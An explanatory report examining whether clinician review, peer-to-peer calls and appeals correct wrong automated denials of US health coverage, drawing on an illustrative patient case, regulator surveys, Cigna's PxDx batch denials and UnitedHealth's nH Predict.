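# Does clinician review correct wrong automated denials of care? Peer-to-peer calls and appeals as safeguards

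## How an automated denial is made and who reviews it

In the United States, health insurers cover many costly services, such as scans, operations and stays in nursing facilities, only if the doctor obtains their approval before treatment. This is called prior authorization. Insurers also check care while the patient is receiving it (concurrent review) and after it has ended (retrospective review). Checks of clinical need are usually grouped under the term utilization review, although KFF, a health policy research organisation, warns in its brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that state and federal definitions differ. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, says in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI is shaping medical coverage decisions* (2026) that insurers now use artificial intelligence in all of these checks.

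An automated denial is a refusal of coverage that software issued or recommended, or that followed after software flagged the case for scrutiny, whether or not a clinician signed it. A denial is wrong if the care met the coverage rules on the facts of the case. The usual safeguard against wrong denials is a clinician, who may read the case before the refusal, discuss it with the treating doctor afterwards, or decide an appeal. Whether the clinician can catch a wrong denial depends a good deal on what information the software passes on.

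### Medical necessity and the insurance programmes

Most of these disputes are about medical necessity, meaning whether care is clinically appropriate under the plan's or programme's coverage criteria. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has applied such a test since 1965. Its statute excludes anything that is not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury", as quoted in *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler's 2026 note in the *Columbia Law Review*. Neither Congress nor the health department has ever issued a binding definition of those words. Because they are vague, a decision-maker can take account of the individual patient and of new medical knowledge. But two honest physicians can also read the same chart and disagree, so some denials are hard to call right or wrong.

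In traditional Medicare, the government pays providers directly and has seldom required prior authorization, though since January 2026 it has been testing AI-assisted prior authorization for certain services in six states. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits and use prior authorization widely. These plans had 32.8 million members in 2024, which Ziegler puts at 54 percent of the eligible population. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, however much care the member receives, so the insurer keeps more money each time it refuses a service. Doctors who are paid for each service have an incentive to provide more care, and Congress chose the fixed payment partly to counter that incentive. By law, Medicare Advantage members keep the rights and protections of traditional Medicare.

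Outside Medicare, most people with private insurance have it through an employer or buy an individual policy, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes.

### From the doctor's order to the reviewer's screen

The following case is invented. Mrs Hall, who is 81 and belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, breaks her hip and has surgery. Four days later she can walk 20 feet if a therapist holds on to her. Her hospital doctor orders three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which gives daily nursing and therapy to patients who no longer need hospital care. A case manager at the hospital sends the plan a form with the relevant codes, along with 60 pages of records.

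A program first applies fixed rules to the request. It checks the codes against tables to see whether Mrs Hall is a member, whether the service needs prior authorization, whether the diagnosis fits the service, and whether the hospital attached the required forms. Insurers have used such decision trees for years. The reviewer gets a list of checks passed and failed, so she can see exactly which rule the request failed, but she learns nothing about the patient beyond the codes. Fixed rules can also produce denials that nobody reads. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing medical necessity for each claim. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the enrollees.

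A predictive model then compares Mrs Hall with past patients. Some models estimate how many days a patient will need in a facility, and others estimate the chance that a request meets the criteria. One insurer described software of the second kind, from the vendor Cohere, in answers to a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. The software looks for patterns linking patients' attributes to earlier decisions reviewed by clinicians, calculates the probability that the new request is medically necessary, and approves it if the probability passes a preset threshold. When a request falls short, such a model can give the reviewer a score or a number of days with very little explanation. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a model trained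 on an insurer's past decisions learns from old denials as if they were correct, and so repeats old mistakes.

Mrs Hall's score falls below the threshold. A language model then goes through the 60 pages and compares what it finds with the plan's criteria. The reviewer receives a summary, extracted passages and perhaps a recommendation. In the NAIC survey, one insurer described a tool that extracts information from scanned documents for a clinician, who must review and edit the output. Another was still exploring summaries of clinical notes. The summary is the most helpful of these to a reviewer in a hurry, but to check it she has to open the pages it was supposed to save her from reading. In this case, the summary includes a finding that Mrs Hall walks 150 feet with a walker, which comes from a clinic note written before her fall.

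Real systems often combine these methods. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) describes tools that use both pattern recognition and defined coverage rules to evaluate a request.

### Routing

Insurers say that their software approves requests and that people handle denials. UnitedHealth Group's finance chief told reporters in July 2026 that artificial intelligence does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, and Cigna and Aetna have said the same, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Many of the insurers' answers to state regulators are consistent with this. One company wrote that its model was built to "automatically approve the auth or send it to be normally reviewed by a human".

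Even so, software that only approves determines which requests a clinician sees. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners told TechTarget that the insurers' claim is technically true, but the technology selects the cases that enter what she calls the "denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so she speaks for the other side of the dispute, but her description of the mechanism matches what insurers told the regulators.

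Suppose a plan receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 meet the coverage rules. The software approves 750 of those and sends the other 150 to clinicians, along with the 100 that don't meet the rules. Requests that should be refused made up 10 percent of the original pile, but they make up 40 percent of the clinicians' pile. A reviewer therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the requests she sees. But 150 of the 250 should still be approved, and each of those arrives with a failed check or a low score attached.

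Routing gives the 750 patients with clear cases a quick answer, and Mello and colleagues note that automatic approval can free medical reviewers for the complicated files. But according to Sutter, reviewers' work has shifted from checking random samples of automatically approved requests to investigating the cases that the software held back. A physician who sees only those cases can't easily notice that Mrs Hall's request looks much like hundreds that were approved automatically.

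### Who reviews the case, and who employs them

Suppose that every reviewer upholds the refusal, so that the case runs its full course.

The first clinician review happens before the denial. A nurse on the plan's staff opens the file. Under this plan's procedure, she can approve the stay but cannot deny it, so she passes the file to a medical director, a physician whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide or sign coverage decisions. If the insurer uses an outside vendor for this work, the physician may work for the vendor instead. Medicare Advantage rules require a health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that Iowa and Georgia have enacted laws that let software take part in a review but require a qualified person to review the case before a clinical denial.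 Mrs Hall's medical director reads the summary, sees "150 feet", concludes that therapy at home would be enough, and signs the denial.

The hospital doctor can then ask for a peer-to-peer call, in which the treating clinician argues the case to the insurer's clinician. The insurer's clinician works for the insurer or its vendor and may be the one who signed the denial. Unlike the earlier review, the call includes someone who has examined Mrs Hall. Her doctor could correct the walking distance in one sentence if the figure comes up.

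An internal appeal is a formal request that the insurer reconsider its denial. A different physician, also paid by the insurer, decides the appeal. By then the file may contain a letter from the hospital doctor and records that were missing earlier.

An insurer may reject an appeal within a day. Ziegler recounts the allegations of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in a class action against UnitedHealth Group. Clemens had been in a skilled nursing facility for ten days when her insurer refused to pay for a longer stay. She could not eat solid food or walk without help, and her doctor had prescribed about three more weeks. She appealed at once, and the insurer rejected the appeal the next day. She went home, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. The plaintiffs allege that the company used artificial intelligence in place of medical professionals. These are claims in a complaint,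 and the account does not show what any reviewer read.

The external reviewer is the first decision-maker who is independent of the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, the reviewer works for a company under contract to the Medicare agency. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a right for people with private coverage to have a denial reviewed by an entity independent of the plan. If the external reviewer also refuses, Mrs Hall can take her case to an administrative law judge, provided enough money is at stake. The judge is a lawyer employed by the federal health department who weighs clinical evidence but is not a clinician. A member of an employer's plan would go to an ordinary court instead.

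So the insurer or its vendor pays the clinicians at every stage through the internal appeal. Mrs Hall or her doctor must file that appeal before an external reviewer can consider the case. If the plan upholds its denial, Medicare Advantage rules require it to send the case to the external reviewer automatically, whereas a patient with private coverage generally has to request external review.

### Four sources of a wrong denial

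Mrs Hall's denial was based on a misread record. Software and people can produce the same denial letter in other ways, and how much a reviewer could discover from the file depends on how the denial was made.

If the hospital had not attached the therapist's assessment, the plan might have refused the stay for lack of information. A careful reviewer can often tell that a document is missing, for instance because the surgeon's note refers to it, but she has to ask the hospital for it to learn what it says. Ziegler points out that such refusals overlap with judgments of medical necessity, since the insurer may be saying that it lacks the information to decide whether the care is necessary.

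A misreading of the record is easier to find because the file contains the dated clinic note and the therapist's notes from after the operation. Anyone who opens these notes will see that the summary is wrong, but a reviewer who reads only the summary will find a coherent case for refusal.

Bad predictions are harder for a reviewer to correct. The model may have scored Mrs Hall low because most patients with her age and diagnosis manage at home, even though she lives alone on the third floor of a building with no lift. Mello and colleagues observe that electronic health records often lack information on social support outside the clinic, and that training data may not reflect recent changes in coverage policy. The reviewer can set the score aside and judge the record for herself, but if the record omits Mrs Hall's living situation, it will mislead the reviewer too. In the regulators' survey,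 15 companies said they did not document the accuracy of model outcomes, while 69 said they did, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a summary memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025).

Finally, the plan's criteria may be stricter than Medicare's coverage rules. Suppose that Mrs Hall can walk 60 feet with help, and that the plan reserves facility stays for patients who cannot walk 50, a limit that Medicare's rules do not contain. The denial would then be wrong even if the file were complete, the summary accurate and the prediction sound. Reading the file more closely would only confirm that Mrs Hall does not meet the plan's criteria. To find the error, the reviewer would have to compare those criteria with Medicare's rules, which are not in the file. To correct it, she would also have to be willing and free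 to depart from her employer's criteria.

Careful reading of the file would reliably expose only the misread note. To find missing documents or facts about the patient's life, a reviewer needs to contact the people treating her. If a criterion is too strict, the reviewer needs to be able to question the criterion itself.

### How many insurers use AI for these tasks

For the latest survey by state insurance regulators, sixteen states sent questions to large health insurers in October 2024. Ninety-three companies replied by early 2025, and the NAIC published the results that May. Overall, 84 percent reported using AI or machine learning for any purpose, including marketing and fraud detection. The percentages for prior authorization are lower and depend heavily on whether one counts companies that are still planning or experimenting. The table gives the answers of the 76 companies that sell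 individual policies.

| Use of AI | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 (34%) | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 (68%) | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 (12%) | 4 |
| Other prior authorization tasks | 20 (26%) | 9 |
| Contracting with utilization management vendors that use AI | 34 (45%) | 28 |

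Humphreys reports the same imbalance in the large-group insurance market, where 45 of the 66 companies were using, planning or exploring AI for approvals and 5 for denials.

These figures should be read with caution, partly because the companies were describing themselves to their own regulators. The results are also not fully consistent. A separate table in the NAIC report counts only 18 companies with any AI in production for prior authorization, fewer than the 29 that reported it for approvals alone. The regulators left out scorecards that map fixed inputs to fixed decisions, so a denial by simple code-matching would not be counted as AI. The survey also contains no figure for a plan like Mrs Hall's. It did not cover Medicare Advantage or self-funded employer plans, which together insure a very large share of the people whose care is subject to prior authorization.

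The small number in the denial row is the easiest to misread, because an insurer whose software approves the easy requests and sends the rest to a medical director can truthfully answer that it does not use AI to review requests for denial. Any refusal that follows is still an automated denial in the sense used here, because software selected the request for scrutiny.

None of the survey's questions on prior authorization covered how often a clinician overruled the software. Regulators have since moved towards asking about this. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a draft guide for examiners, circulated in November 2026, that would have them consider whether a human reviewer has real authority to reverse a decision, whether reversals happen, and at what rate.

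## Three views of what clinician review achieves

Insurers, doctors' organisations and health-law scholars disagree about how much a clinician's review protects a patient like Mrs Hall. Insurers, with the Medicare agency's support, say that a clinician reviews every clinical denial and that appeals catch the remaining mistakes. The American Medical Association (AMA), patient advocates and people suing insurers reply that the review is often a formality and that few patients ever appeal. Some scholars and legislators say review can work, but only if the reviewer has the time, expertise, authority and independence to disagree.

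### The insurers' case

Sandeep Dadlani, who heads UnitedHealth's data and technology division, said in the Miami Herald's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026), "We only approve using AI. We never deny using AI." On this view, the software can't hurt Mrs Hall, because a clinician still considers any request it doesn't approve, and has more time to do so once the software has approved the easy ones.

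Whether reviewers get that extra time depends on staffing. UnitedHealth expects to cut its operating costs by almost $1 billion this year, largely through AI, so it may use some of the time saved to reduce costs instead.

Cigna makes a similar case. Andy Fanning, one of its vice presidents, told Innovation Leader (2024), "Above all else, a human must be in the loop." In The Cigna Group's *Customer Transparency Report*, which covers 2025, the company counts more than 3,000 clinicians in its review process, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. About 53 percent of the electronic requests that Cigna approved were approved within minutes under fixed rules, without manual review. Fewer than 2 percent of customers had a request denied, partly because fewer than 6 percent went through prior authorization. If both percentages are close to their upper limits, about one in three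 of those who went through it had at least one initial denial.

Cigna adds that it can reverse an initial denial after a peer-to-peer call or an appeal. In an October 2024 survey of members of AHIP, the insurers' trade association, plans reported that they eventually approved 97 percent of requests for medical services in the commercial market and 98 percent in Medicare Advantage, according to AHIP's *Prior Authorization* (2025). AHIP says that initial denials often result from incomplete information. If so, a later approval may mean that the doctor supplied a missing document and that the first reviewer judged the original file correctly.

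Services vary widely around these averages. In June 2024, UnitedHealthcare denied 66 percent of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

Insurers also argue that review protects patients. AHIP gives the example of a patient with abdominal pain whose doctor orders a CT scan. The insurer can steer the patient towards an ultrasound first, which is cheaper and uses no radiation. Review can also catch dangerous combinations of drugs. Jeanette Thornton, AHIP's head of policy, says in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms* (2026) that up to a quarter of American health care is wasteful or even harmful, and that premiums would rise by 5 percent a year without prior authorization.

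The CT example is plausible, and a critic of automated denials could accept it. The larger numbers are weaker support. AHIP's breakdown of the wasted quarter includes poor coordination, outdated technology and fraud, and refusing a scan does little about the first two. Thornton did not explain how anyone had calculated the 5 percent. AHIP's *Reducing Scope of Claims Subject to Prior Authorization* (2026) does report one measured effect, a 9 percent fall in low-value imaging requests at Independence Blue Cross. But that programme exempts doctors with a good record from prior authorization, so the fall isn't evidence that reviewing their requests would have done the same.

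### The pledge of June 2025

On 23 June 2025, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Mehmet Oz, who runs the Medicare agency, met insurers to announce six voluntary promises. The plans involved cover nearly eight in ten Americans, according to the agency's press release (CMS, 2025). Oz said voluntary action by the private sector was "how these types of issues should be solved", and that his agency would evaluate progress.

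The table gives the promises as AHIP published them. The progress column draws on AHIP's survey, Thornton's interview, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* (2026) and KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026).

| Promise | Deadline | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use a common electronic format for requests | January 2027 | Standards cover 66 services; eight signatories did not join in April 2026 |
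| Require prior authorization for fewer services | January 2026 | Insurers report an 11% reduction |
| Honour a previous insurer's approval for 90 days after a patient switches plans | January 2026 | Insurers say they will do so |
| Explain denials clearly and provide staff to help members | January 2026 | Insurers report clearer letters |
| Give at least 80% of approvals in real time | 2027 | About 20% of medical requests in 2024 |
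| Have a clinician review denials based on medical necessity | Already in effect | Insurers call this existing practice |

The last promise matters most here, but it changed nothing, since AHIP said insurers were already doing it. It requires review by a "licensed and qualified clinician" but sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the clinician to open the medical record. A medical director who reads "150 feet" in Mrs Hall's summary and signs the denial would arguably have kept the promise. The promise also covers only denials based on medical necessity. If the plan had refused Mrs Hall's stay because the therapist's assessment was missing, it could argue that no clinician needed to review the denial, even though AHIP names missing information as a common reason for initial denials.

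Insurers have sometimes made the promise sound stronger than it is. Every plan that responded to AHIP's survey said it did not use AI to deny care on clinical grounds *without clinician review*. A highlighted box on the same page omits those last three words, which makes it seem that the plans don't use AI in such denials at all. In 2026, the insurers' associations AHIP and BCBSA presented a set of slides called *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* to state regulators. One slide has the heading "AI Limited to Approvals" above a commitment that requires only that a clinician review the denial. The slides do not show how often that clinician disagrees with the software.

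The 11 percent reduction is an estimate based on 2024 requests. Each insurer listed the procedure codes it had removed from its prior authorization list, then counted how many of its 2024 requests those removals would have eliminated. AHIP published the total, 6.5 million, without independent checks. The calculation is reasonable as a projection, but AHIP mentions no deduction for codes that insurers added, and the Blue Cross association says that plans may still add services. Darryl Drevna of AMGA, which represents medical groups, says in TechTarget's *What providers really need to streamline prior authorizations* that the volume of requests looks about the same as a year earlier.

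If 6.5 million requests are 11 percent of the total, the plans were handling about 59 million a year. At final denial rates of 2 to 3 percent, they would refuse between 1.2 and 1.8 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the two surveys cover different groups of plans. But a final approval rate of 97 percent doesn't settle the argument, because even if reviewers were right about nine in ten refusals, more than 100,000 would be wrong each year.

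Individual companies have reported further cuts. Cigna stopped requiring prior authorization for 345 tests, procedures and services, and estimates that this eliminated about 521,000 requests a year. Aetna now combines some requests, so that one approval for a hip replacement also covers the related X-rays and medicines. UnitedHealthcare promised in May 2026 to eliminate 30 percent of its remaining prior authorization volume by the end of the year, according to UnitedHealth Group. Aetna's president, Steve Nelson, said in Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026) that there was "no question that we need to make more progress".

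The promise to cut volume did not apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover about 79 percent of Cigna's medical customers. In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers agreed to reform prior authorization in their own plans (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*).

Enforcement is the weakest part of the insurers' pledge. Oz had spoken of public dashboards to track the insurers, but KFF Health News found none a year later, and federal officials did not answer its questions about accountability. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician who stood beside Kennedy at the announcement, now says the pledge has "no teeth".

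### The critics' case

The AMA disputes the claim that a person reviews each denial. Its then president, Bruce Scott, said that insurers use automated systems to create "systematic batch denials with little or no human review" (Lubell, 2025, *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*, published by the AMA). A clinician's name on the letter would not disprove this, because if software prepares denials faster than a physician can read the underlying records, the physician can sign them all without meaningfully reviewing any.

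Patients cannot easily find out how carefully a clinician reviewed their case. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* points out that no standard requires plans to disclose who makes these decisions. Mrs Hall would receive a letter giving a reason for the denial, but it would not tell her how long the medical director had spent on her case.

The plaintiffs in the class action against UnitedHealth that includes Carol Clemens's claim allege that the company overrode treating physicians by relying on a model it knew had "a 90 percent error rate", as quoted in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). UnitedHealth disputes the claims and says it did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions.

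Critics also doubt that appeals can make up for poor review, because patients and physicians have to file them and often do not. In an AMA survey of 1,000 practising physicians, only 20 percent said they always appeal an adverse decision. As reasons for not appealing, 67 percent cited past experience that made them doubt they would succeed, 55 percent cited a lack of staff or other resources, and more than half said the patient could not wait. According to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, federal inspectors found that patients and providers in Medicare Advantage appealed 18 percent of denials of nursing-facility admission in June 2024, and that insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed.

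An insurer can therefore save money on wrong denials even if it reverses nearly every one that a patient contests. Murphy believes some insurers count on this. He told KFF Health News that they design the process to deny care immediately "with the hope that people will give up".

The argument about appeals is the better supported half of this case. It doesn't depend on assumptions about what happens inside an insurer's office, and the doctors' reasons for not appealing are believable. But the 20 percent figure is easy to misread because it includes only doctors who *always* appeal. A doctor who contests nine denials in ten isn't counted.

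The evidence for nominal review is thinner. The AMA's best-known number, that 61 percent of physicians fear AI is increasing denials, measures what doctors believe about a process they can't see. The introduction to Lubell's article says that over 60 percent of doctors say AI tools systematically deny necessary care, which overstates the result much as AHIP's highlighted box does. Murphy and others told KFF Health News they suspected that insurers use AI to generate denials.

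The critics don't all want the same remedy. Scott objected to "unregulated and unsupervised" AI, and the AMA has called for oversight and disclosure. Both positions imply that properly supervised software might be acceptable. Anthony Wright of Families USA, a patient advocacy group, told Axios that voluntary commitments "are not a substitute for a solution in statute".

### Review that works only under certain conditions

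Michelle Mello and her colleagues at Stanford also worry that review may be nominal, because human reviewers may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check an AI recommendation effectively. But they think AI could also help doctors' offices submit complete requests and make appeals easier to write. Stanford Health Policy summarises their article in *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

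Mrs Hall's case shows why each condition might matter. To find the error in the summary, the medical director needs time to look through the 60 pages. She also needs enough experience of rehabilitation to find it odd that an 81-year-old could walk 150 feet four days after hip surgery. She then needs the authority to approve the stay against the software's recommendation without first persuading a manager. And if her employer judges her by how much care she refuses, she has a reason not to look carefully.

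Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, raised the question of authority in their July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare. Their subcommittee had investigated the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, all of which insisted that only human reviewers could issue final denials. But according to the letter, investigators documented ways employees "may have been pressured" to follow the machine's recommendations. The senators were describing a risk, and did not claim to know how many decisions it had changed. They asked how many of the company's reviewers are medical doctors, how many are contractors, and what the company has done since October 2025 to stop predictive software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

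Other legislators have focused on collecting data. In July 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee unanimously advanced a bill that would require Medicare Advantage plans to report which services need prior authorization and information on denials, according to KFF Health News. These reports would help show whether review works, but they would not give reviewers more time.

The conditional view is the easiest to accept, partly because it is hard to refute. Whenever a reviewer misses an error, someone can say that she needed more time or a different employer. The view is testable only if it predicts that particular changes would make reviewers catch meaningfully more wrong denials. Mello and colleagues acknowledge that the public data can't yet show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse. Mello blames the insurers, who "complain that they are wrongfully vilified" but have not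 released the information that would support their claims.

### What would settle the disagreement

All sides could agree that a clinician signs each clinical denial and that most requests end in approval, but they would still disagree about what the clinician did before signing and what happened to patients who never appealed.

One factual question is whether reviewers examine the file. An insurer's computer system can log which documents a reviewer opens and for how long. If the logs showed that physicians regularly signed denials without opening the clinical notes, the insurers' account would be wrong in substance. If logs from several large insurers showed that reviewers read the notes and called the hospital when something was missing, that would be strong evidence against the claim that review is nominal.

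A reviewer can read the whole file and still accept a bad recommendation, so it also matters whether reviewers disagree with the software when it is wrong. The rate at which they overrule it isn't enough to show this, because a reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten may be rejecting the wrong ones. A better test would use files like Mrs Hall's, in which independent clinicians have already identified an error. If reviewers working at their normal pace missed most of the errors, that would be strong evidence against the insurers' view. Catching most of them would undermine much of the critics' case and suggest that the scholars' concern about present working conditions is exaggerated. The strongest evidence against the conditional view would be a finding that reviewers with ample time, the right specialty and no financial stake did no better than the others.

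Overturn rates can't show whether calls and appeals reach the denials that were wrong, because they cover only contested cases. To find out, independent clinicians would need to judge a random sample of unchallenged denials. Finding many wrong ones would refute the claim that appeals correct the remaining errors. If they found very few, the critics' argument from low appeal rates would be weaker, because most patients who gave up would have had little to gain. Evidence that external reviewers upheld known wrong denials as often as the insurers' own physicians did would also count against the emphasis on independence.

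The last dispute is whether the benefit of review justifies its cost. Insurers have recently stopped requiring prior authorization for some services, which offers a partial test. If use of those services and their complication rates stay the same, reviewing them was probably preventing little waste or harm. A sharp rise in useless scans or avoidable injuries would count against critics who see prior authorization mainly as an obstacle. However, insurers say that they chose services with clear guidelines and consistent use, so the results may not apply to the riskier services they still review. Evidence on cost could also count against the conditional view. If careful review of a service cost more than the useless and harmful care it prevented, dropping the approval requirement would make more sense than giving the reviewer more time.

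## Whether insurers' reviewers examine cases before denying them

The clearest evidence that physicians have signed denials without opening the file comes from Cigna, and it concerns small bills for care patients had already received. For larger decisions, such as whether a plan will pay for Mrs Hall's stay, the records show high denial rates and pressure on reviewers, but contain little evidence of what reviewers read.

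### Cigna's PxDx

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, signed the denial letter. The investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that she had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

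She did so with Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system. Cigna listed certain tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. When a bill arrived after treatment, software checked the procedure and diagnosis against this list. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed such denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare.

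The best-known figure about PxDx is that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. ProPublica attributes it to internal documents covering two months of 2022 and more than 300,000 denials, but does not show the calculation. Its reporters also saw a Cigna spreadsheet listing how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors said those cases were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

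The spreadsheet supports much the same conclusion without the average. It lists 121,000 denials by Dopke in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Paul Rossi, who denied more than 63,000, would have had less than twenty.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with correct codes, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said that PxDx never denied anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. This was true of van Terheyden, who was billed for his test after he had received it.

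For at least one service, Cigna's own records cast doubt on the claim about faster payment. In 2014, the company was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without review, so there was little delay to remove. Cigna added the test to the PxDx list after estimating in a company presentation that doing so would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The system may still have sped up payment for other services, since nobody outside the company knows how many claims it approved.

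Nobody read the files because of the cost. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which a nurse screened and a physician reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost about the same, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. Batch signing made denials cheap, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Muney argued that reviewing every claim by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors and would make medicine more expensive. He is probably right about the cost. If regulators required a real review of each small claim, insurers would probably go back to paying most of them.

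### What a one-second review proves

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time reading files for five minutes each, they would have read 1,200, or 0.4 percent. If the average is accurate, physicians could have read the records in only a tiny minority of cases, and in the rest their signature added nothing to the software's result.

The denials may still have been right. Suppose a plan covers a vitamin D test only for patients with certain symptoms, and two claims arrive with the same unlisted diagnosis code. The first patient is healthy, and her doctor ordered the test out of habit. The second has bone pain, which his doctor wrote in the notes but left out of the billing code. A reviewer denies each claim in 1.2 seconds. The first denial is right, and a physician who studied the chart for twenty minutes would have denied the claim too.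 The second is wrong, but nobody could discover that without opening the notes.

Van Terheyden's claim was of the second kind. Seven months after the test, an external reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Before that, a different Cigna doctor had upheld the denial on appeal because the patient's records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency. The appeal letter refers to the records, so somebody had apparently looked at them. The decision was still wrong, because a patient can hardly document a deficiency before the test that detects it.

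Cigna's original letter told van Terheyden that his test was medically unnecessary, a clinical judgment, but the software had established only that two codes did not match. Medicare and Medicaid also automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but their system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law, which requires objective and flexible evaluation. A former executive said that some colleagues had thought PxDx might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers had approved it. After the story appeared, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce asked Cigna for documents, ProPublica reported.

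### What nH Predict does

Much of the argument about Medicare Advantage concerns naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. UnitedHealth Group has owned naviHealth since 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates how much function the patient will regain in a nursing facility, how much therapy she will need, how long she will stay, and what help she will need afterwards. It also estimates her risk of returning to hospital and where patients like her usually go next.

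Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that in practice only such a facility can provide. None of these estimates is a coverage rule, so if Mrs Hall still meets that test on day 20, it makes no difference that similar patients left on day 16.

UnitedHealth Group says people make every decision. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals) work directly with patients and facilities. Like the nurse at Mrs Hall's plan, they can approve coverage but must pass any possible denial to a physician. The company says these physicians, about 122 medical directors, review each patient's clinical information individually and do not rely on nH Predict.

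However, the filing also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility. The algorithm could therefore affect when a patient's coverage comes into question even if, as the company says, it does not decide coverage. If the software predicts 16 days for Mrs Hall, her coordinator might schedule a review for day 15, but might wait until day 23 if it predicts 24 days. Each review is another chance to end coverage, so earlier reviews can produce more denials even if the physicians judge every file the same way. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment and that periodic assessments are consistent with Medicare's requirements.

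*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a denial that closely matched a prediction. naviHealth projected in a document that a patient who entered a facility in June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. An accurate prediction followed by an honest review would also produce this match, and UnitedHealth says the patient was admitted a month before naviHealth began working for its plans. Records of many patients would be more informative, especially if they showed that coverage ended near the predicted date even for people who were recovering more slowly than expected.

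Staff targets could produce that pattern. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pushed employees to follow the algorithm. According to a summary of the reporting by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reviewers' performance goals included keeping strictly to the algorithm's recommendations. Such a goal would give a coordinator a reason to refer Mrs Hall's case to a medical director once her predicted stay had run out, whatever her condition. Even if the physician then decided without seeing the prediction, the algorithm would still have shaped the outcome. The evidence for these targets is so far STAT's reporting, which no court has yet ruled on.

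The company's statements also leave some doubt about nH Predict's role in admissions. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested the algorithm made admission decisions. But according to the 2026 filing, coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies they used it for some part of it before then.

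### Denial rates at the three largest insurers

The Senate investigators obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. Together these companies covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The investigators compared requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) with all requests. Their figures cover admissions to skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities (which provide more intensive therapy) and long-term acute care hospitals (which treat critically ill patients for long periods).

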